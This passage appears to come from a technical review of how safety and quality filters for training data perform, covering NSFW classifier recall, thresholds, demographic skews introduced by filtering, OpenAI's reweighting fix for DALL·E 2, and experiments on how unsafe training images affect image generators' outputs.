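Developers can also label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, then correct for unflagged ones being far more common. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) did this in *DIFFUSIONDB* for a collection of 14 million images that people had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using the LAION classifier that had caught 96.45% of the NSFW images in its own test.

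In their balanced sample of 5,000 pictures, the classifier's recall was 97%. The sample probably contained about 790 correctly flagged pictures and 22 misses. But in the full collection, unflagged pictures outnumber flagged ones by about 80 to 1, judging by the size of the correction, so those 22 misses count as nearly 1,800. After the correction, recall was 30%. Precision needs no correction, and it was 31.5%. (The same weighting can also provide an estimate of how many NSFW images the whole collection contains.)

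This kind of recall estimate depends on very few pictures. If the sample had happened to contain 14 misses, the corrected recall would have been about 41%, and with 33 misses it would have been about 23%. Both figures are far below the 96% from LAION's test.

The test pictures probably explain much of the difference. Schuhmann and colleagues inspected theirs to make sure every label was right, which is easiest with clear examples. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a chat server that bans NSFW content, and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter had already blurred the pictures it recognised as explicit. Much of what remained was therefore material another filter had missed. These pictures were also AI-generated, while LAION had trained its classifier largely on pictures from the web.

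False-positive rates vary just as much. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested LAION's later, CLIP-based classifier on three collections that they considered free of NSFW images. One contained pictures without people. The other two contained pictures of people, one drawn from MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other from Google Conceptual Captions, which was gathered automatically from the web.

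| LAION classifier | Images | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | LAION's own test set | 96.45% | 7.96% |
| Earlier | Stable Diffusion pictures | about 30% | about 0.9% |
| Later | Pictures without people | not measured | 0.009% |
| Later | MSCOCO, people | not measured | 2.1% |
| Later | Google Conceptual Captions, people | not measured | 7.5% |

(The 0.9% follows from Wang and colleagues' other figures.)

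The later classifier wrongly flagged 1 of 11,685 pictures without people, but 834 of 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions, or 7.5%. Its false-positive rate on a pool therefore depends on the mix of pictures in it. If four fifths of a pool resembled the pictures without people and one fifth resembled the pictures of people, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1.5% of the pool. A developer who had tested it only on landscapes and furniture would expect almost no false positives in that pool.

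Leu and colleagues did not measure how many NSFW images the classifier misses, because they knew of no reliable labelled collection of such images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping them. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, warns against using the classifier's training images as a test, because not all of their labels were checked by hand, and points to a separate, hand-labelled test set.

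### Thresholds

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but also makes the filter remove more harmless items. LAION recommends a threshold of 0.5 for its NSFW score, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), while Leu and colleagues used 0.7. Futeral and colleagues removed images that scored above 0.4 on a CSAM classifier, saying they preferred recall to precision. But they set their face detector's threshold at 0.99 because it often marked faces in pictures without people.

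The right threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that leaving in a target costs $c_m$ and losing a harmless item costs $c_h$. An item that is a target with probability $p$ is worth removing if $p\,c_m>(1-p)\,c_h$, or

$$p>\frac{c_h}{c_h+c_m}.$$

A developer who thinks missing an explicit picture is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one should remove every picture with more than a 10% chance of being explicit.

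A classifier's score is usually not this probability, however, even if it lies between 0 and 1. About 40% of the images on which LAION trained its earlier classifier were NSFW. If the scores were accurate for that mixture, half of the training images with a score of 0.5 would be NSFW. In a pool with 1% NSFW images, the odds are lower by the factor

$$\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.4/0.6}\approx0.015,$$

so a picture with the same score has only about a 1.5% chance of being NSFW. A developer who removes everything above 0.5 from such a pool is acting as if one missed NSFW picture were as bad as losing 66 harmless ones. That may be a reasonable choice, but a threshold of 0.5 does not look like it.

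### Combining detectors

As with model judges, the result of combining several detectors depends on how many of them must flag an item. The following figures are for three hypothetical detectors, each with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, in a pool where 1% of items are targets. They assume that the detectors err independently.

| Remove an item if | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
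|---|---|---|---|
| one particular detector flags it | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 3.0% | 25% |
| at least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.03% | 97% |
| all three flag it | 51.2% | 0.0001% | almost 100% |

Requiring two flags improves on a single detector in every column, but shared errors reduce this advantage. If all three detectors missed the same 20% of targets, removing every picture that any of them flagged would catch 80% of targets, the same as one detector, and could remove up to three times as many harmless pictures.

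In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used this rule for an open dataset of 103.8 million pictures for training image generators. They combined two public NSFW detectors with one of their own and removed a picture if any of them flagged it, hoping that each would catch some of what the others missed. This removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool at that stage. They knowingly accepted some false positives. When they looked at pictures that one of the public detectors had scored just above its threshold, most were mild or even harmless, and the nudity was typically in a sculpture or painting.

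Futeral and colleagues set their NSFW filter to flag an image only when both of its detectors did. They had found that one detector was gender-biased and that the other produced many false positives on pictures without people. Requiring agreement prevents some of these mistakes, but an explicit image that either detector misses stays in the dataset unless another image in the same document causes the filter to delete the whole document.

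### What a search for neighbours can show

Aubin and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed any harmful content. They took a small seed set of NSFW images and used embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to find its 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered pool. They looked at these neighbours, found no further harmful content and took this as evidence that their filters were effective.

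A neighbour search can find pictures that a small random sample would almost certainly miss, because it targets those most likely to be explicit. If one in 10,000 of the 118.6 million remaining pictures were NSFW, there would be nearly 12,000 of them, but a random sample of 100 would include one only about 1% of the time. If all three detectors had missed a large group of pictures similar to the seeds, the neighbour search would probably have found some of them.

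But finding nothing does not put an upper limit on the share of NSFW pictures in the pool. The rule of three requires a random sample, and Aubin and colleagues chose these 100 pictures for their similarity to the seeds. For the same reason, the result cannot be used to estimate recall. If the seeds were typical pornographic photographs, the search covered the kind of picture that NSFW detectors probably recognise best. An explicit drawing, or a small naked figure in a crowded scene, may not resemble any of the seeds, so the search could miss it.

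A harder test would start from explicit pictures the detectors had missed, as OpenAI did when it improved its filters for DALL·E 2. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that safety filters do not have perfect recall, and advise developers who use the dataset to also check their models' output.

### Disagreement about the label

People often disagree about whether a picture is a target, even when they use the same written definitions, but the calculations so far are based on every picture having a clear answer. For *UnsafeBench*, researchers collected 12,932 possibly unsafe pictures by searching for keywords such as those in OpenAI's content policy. Two of them independently labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third labelled the pictures they disagreed on.

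They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their result was 0.47, which they describe as moderate. Given how often they used each label, this corresponds to two people agreeing on roughly two thirds of the pictures. The researchers then left out the 2,786 pictures that they could not judge, more than a fifth of the total, so the benchmark cannot show how classifiers handle such pictures.

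The searches had selected images that were likely to be unsafe, and people would probably agree more often on a random sample of the web, most of which is plainly harmless. But when targets are rare, even a few labelling mistakes can distort an estimate of recall. Suppose 0.03% of the images a filter keeps are NSFW, and reviewers recognise all of these but wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless ones as NSFW. They would report that 0.13% of the kept images were NSFW, more than four times the true share. Reviewers could correct most of this error by rechecking every image labelled NSFW, which would take little time because there are so few.

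Some disagreements are about the definition, so a second look cannot settle them. Several NSFW classifiers assign probabilities to the same five classes as LAION's, but their users combine the probabilities differently. Suppose one of these classifiers gives a photograph in a swimwear catalogue 0.7 for "sexy", 0.2 for "porn" and 0.1 for "neutral". Wang and colleagues add up "porn", "hentai" and "sexy", so it scores 0.9 and counts as NSFW. Futeral and colleagues leave out "sexy" and remove only images that score above 0.8, so it scores 0.2 and stays in. A recall figure for one definition therefore cannot be compared directly with one for the other.

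Whether a flag is a false positive also depends on how the developer defines what to remove. If the developer wants to remove every naked body, the classifiers in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* would be correct to flag the artworks, and their errors would be the nudes they missed.

Finally, a definition may cover only part of an item. LAION's NSFW score rates the picture and ignores the caption. *Into the LAIONs Den* applied the recommended threshold of 0.5 to a sample of LAION-5B's English pairs and checked the captions with a hate-speech classifier. The image filter had removed some pairs with hateful captions but left others. A test of the pictures alone would not count these as misses.

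## Whose content filters remove and whose they favour

A filter's error rate across a whole data pool can hide large differences between groups of people. If the filter passes some groups' content more often than others', it changes each group's share of the dataset. Several teams have measured such differences, and OpenAI has tried to undo one.

### How unequal pass rates change the mix

Let $s_g$ be the share of the candidate pool that belongs to group $g$, and $p_g$ the group's pass rate. The group's share of the filtered dataset is

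$$s'_g=\frac{s_g\,p_g}{\sum_h s_h\,p_h},$$

where the sum runs over all groups. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset of equal numbers of cat and dog photos and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The share of cats afterwards is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.25}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

For two groups $A$ and $B$, dividing one share by the other gives a simpler rule:

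$$\frac{s'_A}{s'_B}=\frac{s_A}{s_B}\cdot\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

How much a filter skews the mix depends only on the ratio of the groups' pass rates. A filter that keeps 2% of the cats and 1% of the dogs skews the mix exactly as much as one that keeps 50% and 25%. When developers run several filters in a row, the ratios multiply. If dogs pass each of four filters at 90% of the rate cats do, they pass all four at about two thirds of the rate cats do.

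A small difference in quality scores between two groups has a larger relative effect when the threshold is strict. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the second group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A threshold that keeps 30% of the first group keeps 23% of the second, about three quarters of the first group's rate. If the developer raises the threshold to keep only 1% of the first group, it keeps 0.6% of the second, a little more than half the first group's rate.

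### Who passes the CLIP-score rule

Hong and colleagues measured pass rates on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million of the full pool's 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They followed the DataComp team in keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, or 3.84 million pairs. CommonPool doesn't record the traits of people in its pictures, so they inferred these from captions, faces and web addresses, and call them *imputed*.

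Hong and colleagues first searched the captions for words that name an identity, leaving out "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Captions with "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Naming an identity does not always lower a caption's chances, since 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed, twice the average for the pool. Part of that advantage probably arises because these are English words and CLIP learned from English captions.

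The researchers ran 100,000 pictures through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis program, and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces the program labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The male-labelled share of the single-face pictures therefore rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. The table also shows the result for language, which comes from a separate sample of 100,000 captions.

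| Imputed group | Share before filtering | Pass rate | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, among single faces | 58.7% | about 29% | 62.1% |
| Female, among single faces | 41.3% | about 25% | 37.9% |
| English, among captions | 35.5% | 48% | about 57% |
| Other languages, among captions | 64.5% | about 20% | about 43% |

(The pass rates for faces follow from the two surpluses and the gap of 3.8 percentage points that Hong and colleagues report. The approximate figures for language assume that the sample passed at the pool's average rate of 30%.)

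The gap between the sexes is modest but too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Hong and colleagues also checked it with a second method, giving each face in CommonPool the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a set of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race for a research database. They used CLIP embeddings to find the neighbours. The filter kept 28% of the pictures labelled male this way and 25% of those labelled female.

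Among faces that looked younger than 20, those labelled female were more numerous and passed the filter more often, while among older faces, those labelled male were more numerous and passed more often. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that a filter removes the most from groups that are already scarce. Across all the languages they examined, the more common ones also tended to pass more often. After English, the languages with the highest pass rates were Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French.

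Race does not fit the pattern. The second method labelled 66.8% of the faces white, by far the largest group, but these passed less often than the faces it labelled Latino or Black. Only the faces it labelled Asian passed less often than the white group. The labels are less reliable for race than for gender. When tested on faces of people who had reported their own gender and race, the method got every gender right but identified the race of only 65% of the Latina women correctly.

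Pictures from websites with Western country domains or servers in Western countries generally passed filtering more often than those from elsewhere. Much of this gap is due to language. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. The type of website also mattered. Stock photo agencies, which sell pictures with careful descriptions, had a pass rate 20 percentage points above any other category of site.

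The stock photos also show why a low pass rate does not prove that CLIP treats a group unfairly. A group's pictures may come from websites with worse alt texts, and then even an unbiased measure of fit would reject more of them. Hong and colleagues say they have not shown a causal relationship, which would require pictures and captions that differ only in the trait. The mix in the dataset changes either way, but better captions would help if the alt texts are the cause, and a different scoring model would help if CLIP is biased.

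### Who writes the words on the list

C4's word list was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. To sort the documents by variety of English, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on the places they were sent from.

| Most likely variety of English | Share that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
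| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

This is partly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, and a filter that matches single words cannot distinguish that use from an insult.

The word list was nearly seven times as likely to remove a document in African American English as one in White-aligned English. But it is not the main reason why C4 contains so little African American English. The share in the finished corpus is only 0.07%, and the removal rates suggest it would have been about 0.11% without the word list. Either the crawled web pages contained very little African American English, or earlier filters had already removed most of it, or the model used to identify dialect fails to recognise it in web pages, which are longer and more formal than tweets.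 Hong and colleagues tried the same model on captions and found its output hard to interpret.

Dodge and colleagues also measured which identities the removed documents mention. For 22 search patterns they computed the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}=\log\frac{P(\text{removal}\mid\text{mention})}{P(\text{removal})},$$

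which is positive if documents with the mention disappear more often than the average document. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of what the list removed here was the kind of text its users wanted to remove, but a substantial minority was not.

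### Whose writing resembles the reference corpus

Quality filters for text can skew a dataset even without a list of words, because they score pages by how closely they resemble a reference corpus. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3. Their examples of good text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A narrow range of people wrote the text in these sources. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supply the most. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men.

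To find out whose writing such a filter rates highly, they chose 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, because these are texts of one kind by people from different places. They linked each school to data on its area. The filter gives each article a score between 0 and 1. For 968 schools, they estimated how the average score varies with each factor while the others stay the same.

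Two hypothetical public schools illustrate the size of the effects. The first is in an entirely rural county and the second is in an entirely urban one, a difference that adds 6.9 points out of 100 to the second school's average score. The share of adults with a degree is 15% around the first school and 60% around the second, which adds another 2.7 points. Homes near the second school cost eight times as much, which adds 3 points, and the school has eight times as many students, which adds 1.8. Together these differences put the urban school about 14 points ahead.

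Each effect is small, and together the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The subject of an article matters more. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A student at a poor rural school who writes about the election would probably score better than one at a rich urban school who reviews a restaurant.

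To check whether some schools scored higher because they produced more good writing, Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality. The filter gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. It rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below both prize-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' (0.12) but depended heavily on the question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored almost 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, probably because the second question invites personal stories.

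These comparisons are stronger evidence against the filter than the school results, because they suggest that it does not measure whether text is true or well written. If it kept out false or badly written text, a developer could accept that rural schools score a little lower.

### Whose websites survive

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page, where people introduce themselves, extracted occupations and places from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Developers choose different thresholds, so the researchers tested most of the filters at two extremes, keeping only the best-scoring 10% of pages or removing only the worst-scoring 10%. If a filter ignored occupation, both columns of this table would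 show about 10% for every occupation.

| Reference corpus | Kept most often when 10% of pages stay | Removed most often when 10% of pages go |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText | correspondents, 38% | home inspectors, 33% |
| OpenWebText | game developers, 43% | home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondents, 32% | quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | laureates, 35% | wedding planners, 21% |

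These differences come from the reference corpora. Reddit users often link to news and software, so classifiers trained on those links give high scores to pages by journalists and programmers. Few encyclopedia articles or popular links are about inspecting houses. Lucy and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers work partly as topic filters. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the relationship was weak. In the CLIP audit, Hong and colleagues found a slight relationship in the opposite direction, so filters do not all favour high-status work.

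All ten filters tended to keep pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing. A set of fixed rules from the developers of Gopher, a 2021 language model, removed 28.3% of pages by organisations and 25.9% of those by individuals. Organisations include many online shops, whose pages tend to be short and repetitive. Also contrary to expectation, a country's scores had no significant relationship with its economic output, although US schools in wealthier areas had scored higher.

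Geography mattered most for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Part of the difference arises because many East Asian sites sell equipment, a topic that scores badly everywhere, but Asian sites still scored lowest when Lucy and colleagues compared pages on the same topic. They found that the difference also arises because the filters mistake English text with many foreign names for another language, and because some pages contain two languages, such as an English text followed by its Chinese translation. A strict rule like C4's can therefore remove a usable English page because it includes a translation.

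Lucy and colleagues had to discard pages with a low English score before they began, so they probably underestimate this effect. They also tested each filter separately, whereas developers use several in a row. They point out that exclusion does not always harm people, since some would rather not have their writing in a training set.

### Filters that ask a language model

Some developers have since replaced the reference corpus with a model that rates text, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A prominent result is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, describes how it was filtered. A Llama model rated pages for educational content, and a smaller classifier was trained to imitate the ratings. Models trained partly on FineWeb-Edu include the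 Swiss-led open model described in *Apertus* (2025).

The results for GPT-3's filter do not automatically apply to filters that are instructed to keep educational pages, because these do not use a reference corpus of news and encyclopedia articles as their standard. But they also select by topic, and may be no more likely than a Wikipedia classifier to keep a wedding planner's page.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measures what share of the mentions of people, places and other named entities different types of filter remove. One word list removed between 1% and 4.2%, while quality filters based on a document's similarity to other texts removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. Such filters thus deserve at least as much scrutiny as word lists, even though word lists look cruder. The study also compared two classifiers for harmful text and found that one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that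 the other flagged. A developer who replaces one with the other therefore changes whose sentences are removed, even if the stated purpose stays the same.

### The missing women in DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI noticed a skew of this kind in its own data. To test its content filters for DALL·E 2, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

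The filters processed only the images, but OpenAI could measure their effect through the captions. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers were more likely to flag an image if it showed a woman.

The change in the captions is much too small to explain the result for "a ceo" by itself. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.86 to 0.94, so if the captions had mentioned women and men equally often, women's share of those mentions would have fallen from 50% to 47.8%. If 70% of the pictures of chief executives had shown men, the same ratio would have raised that share to only 72%. Perhaps the filters removed far more women from the pictures relevant to this prompt, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small majority. In either case, a small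 average change across all captions can accompany a large change in the output for one prompt. OpenAI does not say how many pictures it generated.

OpenAI corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In the example with cats and dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. In real data, nobody can list every category the filters affected, so OpenAI needed a way to compute each picture's weight automatically.

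Let $p_u(x)$ be the probability of drawing picture $x$ from the unfiltered data and $p_f(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the filtered data. The weighted filtered data match the unfiltered data if

$$w(x)\,p_f(x)=p_u(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}.$$

Neither probability is easy to compute for a picture, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from both datasets and trained a classifier to tell which dataset each came from. By Bayes' rule, with a prior probability of one half for each dataset,

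$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)},\qquad P(\text{filtered}\mid x)=\frac{p_f(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}.$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so the classifier should give a dog photo a 60% chance, which makes its weight 1.5. It should give a cat photo about 43%, which makes its weight 0.75. Each dog photo then counts twice as much as each cat photo, which makes up for the filtered set having half as many dogs as cats.

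This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. For pictures the filter keeps, $p_f(x)$ is $p_u(x)$ divided by the overall pass rate, so a classifier that reproduced the filter's decisions exactly would give them all the same weight and leave the skew in place. The classifier has to detect that dogs have become rarer without learning which dogs the filter removes. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could pick up broad categories but not the filter's exact boundary.

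After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values, and the frequencies of most other words OpenAI checked had also moved closer to their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further on the reweighted data, its output for the prompts that had revealed the problem became much more like the unfiltered model's.

The method restores the proportions of the original data and any bias they contain, so "a ceo" should again produce more men than women. It cannot bring back what the filters removed completely, so it does not help if no photographs of breastfeeding remain. If a few remain, giving them more weight does not restore the variety of those removed. Word counts are only a rough check, because they do not show which women the remaining pictures depict or what those women are doing.

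For the next version, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the most important subcategories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Unlike reweighting, a narrower filter keeps more of the harmless pictures in the dataset.

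Loosening the filters left more work for later stages. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, which OpenAI tried to block by refusing some prompts and checking finished pictures with a classifier, among other measures. By default, people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to look white, young and female. This skew differs from the one in the CEO pictures, but it is unclear how much the new filters contributed, because OpenAI had also changed other parts of the system.

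### Do better test results justify the losses?

Quality filters can improve model performance, as the DataComp team's gain on ImageNet shows, so developers have good reason to use them. Unfiltered web data contains so many useless captions and repeated menus that hardly anyone proposes training on all of it, and Gururangan and colleagues themselves call some selection inevitable.

Hong and colleagues object that the argument depends on what the tests measure. The DataComp tests mostly measure how well a model classifies or retrieves pictures. If a filter removes captions about gay couples and the tests contain none, the removal cannot lower the score, and the filter appears to have no drawbacks. Developers who choose the tests are therefore also choosing what counts as quality, and they rarely explain that choice.

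Experiments with text support part of this objection. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, another filtered collection with more varied and conversational text. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which resemble school and university exams, while those trained on DCLM scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense. A developer who looked only at exam questions would have mistaken FineWeb-Edu's closer resemblance to the exams for better overall quality.

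But the same experiments show that developers do not always have to give up much on one test to do well on another. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better collection on most of the tests. A filter's gain may likewise come from removing spam, in which case making the filter fairer to quilters or to captions about gay couples would lose little of that gain. Developers could check this by comparing the pass rates of filters with similar test scores, then choose the filter with the most equal rates. More filtering also does not always raise scores. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which discarding too much data with a GPT-3-style filter made a model worse at its tasks.

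The critics' evidence is also incomplete. The audits of CLIP, C4's word list and the text quality filters measured which items are removed, but did not compare models trained with and without the filter to see whom the removal affects. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to work badly for the people whose text the list removes. That is plausible, but the share of a group's data that passes a filter does not show how well the resulting model works for that group, and neither does an ImageNet score.

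## What image models learn from filtered data

To find out how filtering changes a model, researchers have to train the same model several times on datasets that differ only in what the filter removed. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) did this for unsafe images in general, such as violence and nudity. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) did it for images of children. In both experiments, filtering made the unwanted images rarer, but the filtered models could still produce them.

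### Seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.9 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures against a written safety policy, labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. Its policy has nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons, hate and self-harm. The researchers made seven training sets by removing these pictures, adding copies of them or drawing smaller random samples.

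They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each set. Each model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, or 25.6 million pictures counting repeats. The fourth column of the table multiplies this number by the unsafe share. Each trained model made 10,000 pictures from a fixed list of prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial, meaning designed to elicit something unsafe. The last column gives the share of these pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

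| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with copies | Times the model processed an unsafe picture | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.3 million | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 2.5 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 310,000 | 23.5% |
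| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe outputs. The same pattern appeared with three other automated judges, but the measured rates varied. For the model trained without unsafe pictures, the share of outputs rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four judges.

Results also vary by chance. Five versions of the 0% model, trained with different random seeds, had averages ranging from about 14% to 19%. Their overall average was 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for five versions of the 1.2% model. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but a two-point difference between single runs could be.

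Unsafe training pictures account for about four percentage points of the 20.6% unsafe outputs that Friedrich and colleagues report. The rest occur even without any unsafe training pictures, and nine tenths of the prompts ask for something unsafe. It is therefore misleading to describe the step from 1.2% unsafe training pictures to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification, as Friedrich and colleagues do.

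### Share and count

In most datasets, the share of unsafe pictures and their number rise together. To separate the two, the researchers first held the share at 1.2% and shrank the dataset, which cut the number of unsafe pictures from 96,000 to 1,200. The outputs became no safer. With the larger datasets, 20.6% to 21.5% of outputs were unsafe, a difference that could be chance. With the smallest, the rate was 23.5%, perhaps because a model trained on so few pictures is worse in general.

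They then put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 7.9 million and a set of 1 million. With the larger set, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% with the smaller one. They conclude that the effect depends on the share of unsafe pictures rather than their number, at least for sets above about a million pictures and with a fixed amount of training.

This is largely because the amount of training is fixed, so a model trained on a smaller set processes each picture more often. It processes each of the 96,000 unsafe pictures about three times in a set of 7.9 million, and about 26 times in a set of 1 million. These comparisons therefore cannot separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the effect of how many times the model processes them.

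To test whether the share or the number of unsafe pictures matters more, the researchers did one further run. They trained a model on a set with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long, which doubled how often it processed an unsafe picture. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, its unsafe outputs hardly changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. The 1.2% model, which had processed just as many unsafe pictures in half the time, reached 20.0%. These results favour the share, but only weakly, because each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points and the 0.6% model is a single run.

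For a developer, the result means that a pool eight times as large does not need a better filter. The same recall leaves eight times as many unsafe pictures in the data, but about the same share, and so about the same rate of unsafe outputs. (Deliberate poisoning of text data is different, since there the count can matter more than the share.)

The effect also levels off. Going from 0% to 1.2% added about four points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a curve in which $p$ is the unsafe share of the training set and $q$ the unsafe share of the outputs, both in percent:

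$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}.$$

At $p=1.2$ the fraction is one half, so the original dataset already had half of the maximum effect. The curve fits well, but it has four adjustable parameters and the seven sets have only four different shares, so a good fit proves little. The levelling-off is still clear from the table.

On the 4,000 prompts, removing half of the unsafe pictures from the training data lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 20.0% to 18.4%, and removing all of them lowered it to 15.6%. If these figures are right, a filter that catches half of the unsafe pictures provides little more than a third of the benefit of one that catches them all.

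### Unsafe pictures from harmless parts

The model trained without flagged pictures still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the training data or the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers.

| Training set | Text encoder | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that LlavaGuard flags | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
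| Nothing that any of the four judges flags | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Real pictures, nothing that LlavaGuard flags | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Nothing that LlavaGuard flags | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Nothing that LlavaGuard flags | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers removed everything that any of the four judges flagged. This took out another 14.7% of the data, and unsafe outputs fell by three points, to 13.6%. Most of the extra removals were probably unnecessary, since at least two of the other three judges flagged only 1.0% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed. In the main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures raised unsafe outputs by about four points, so misses on this scale could explain the three-point drop but not the unsafe outputs that remained.

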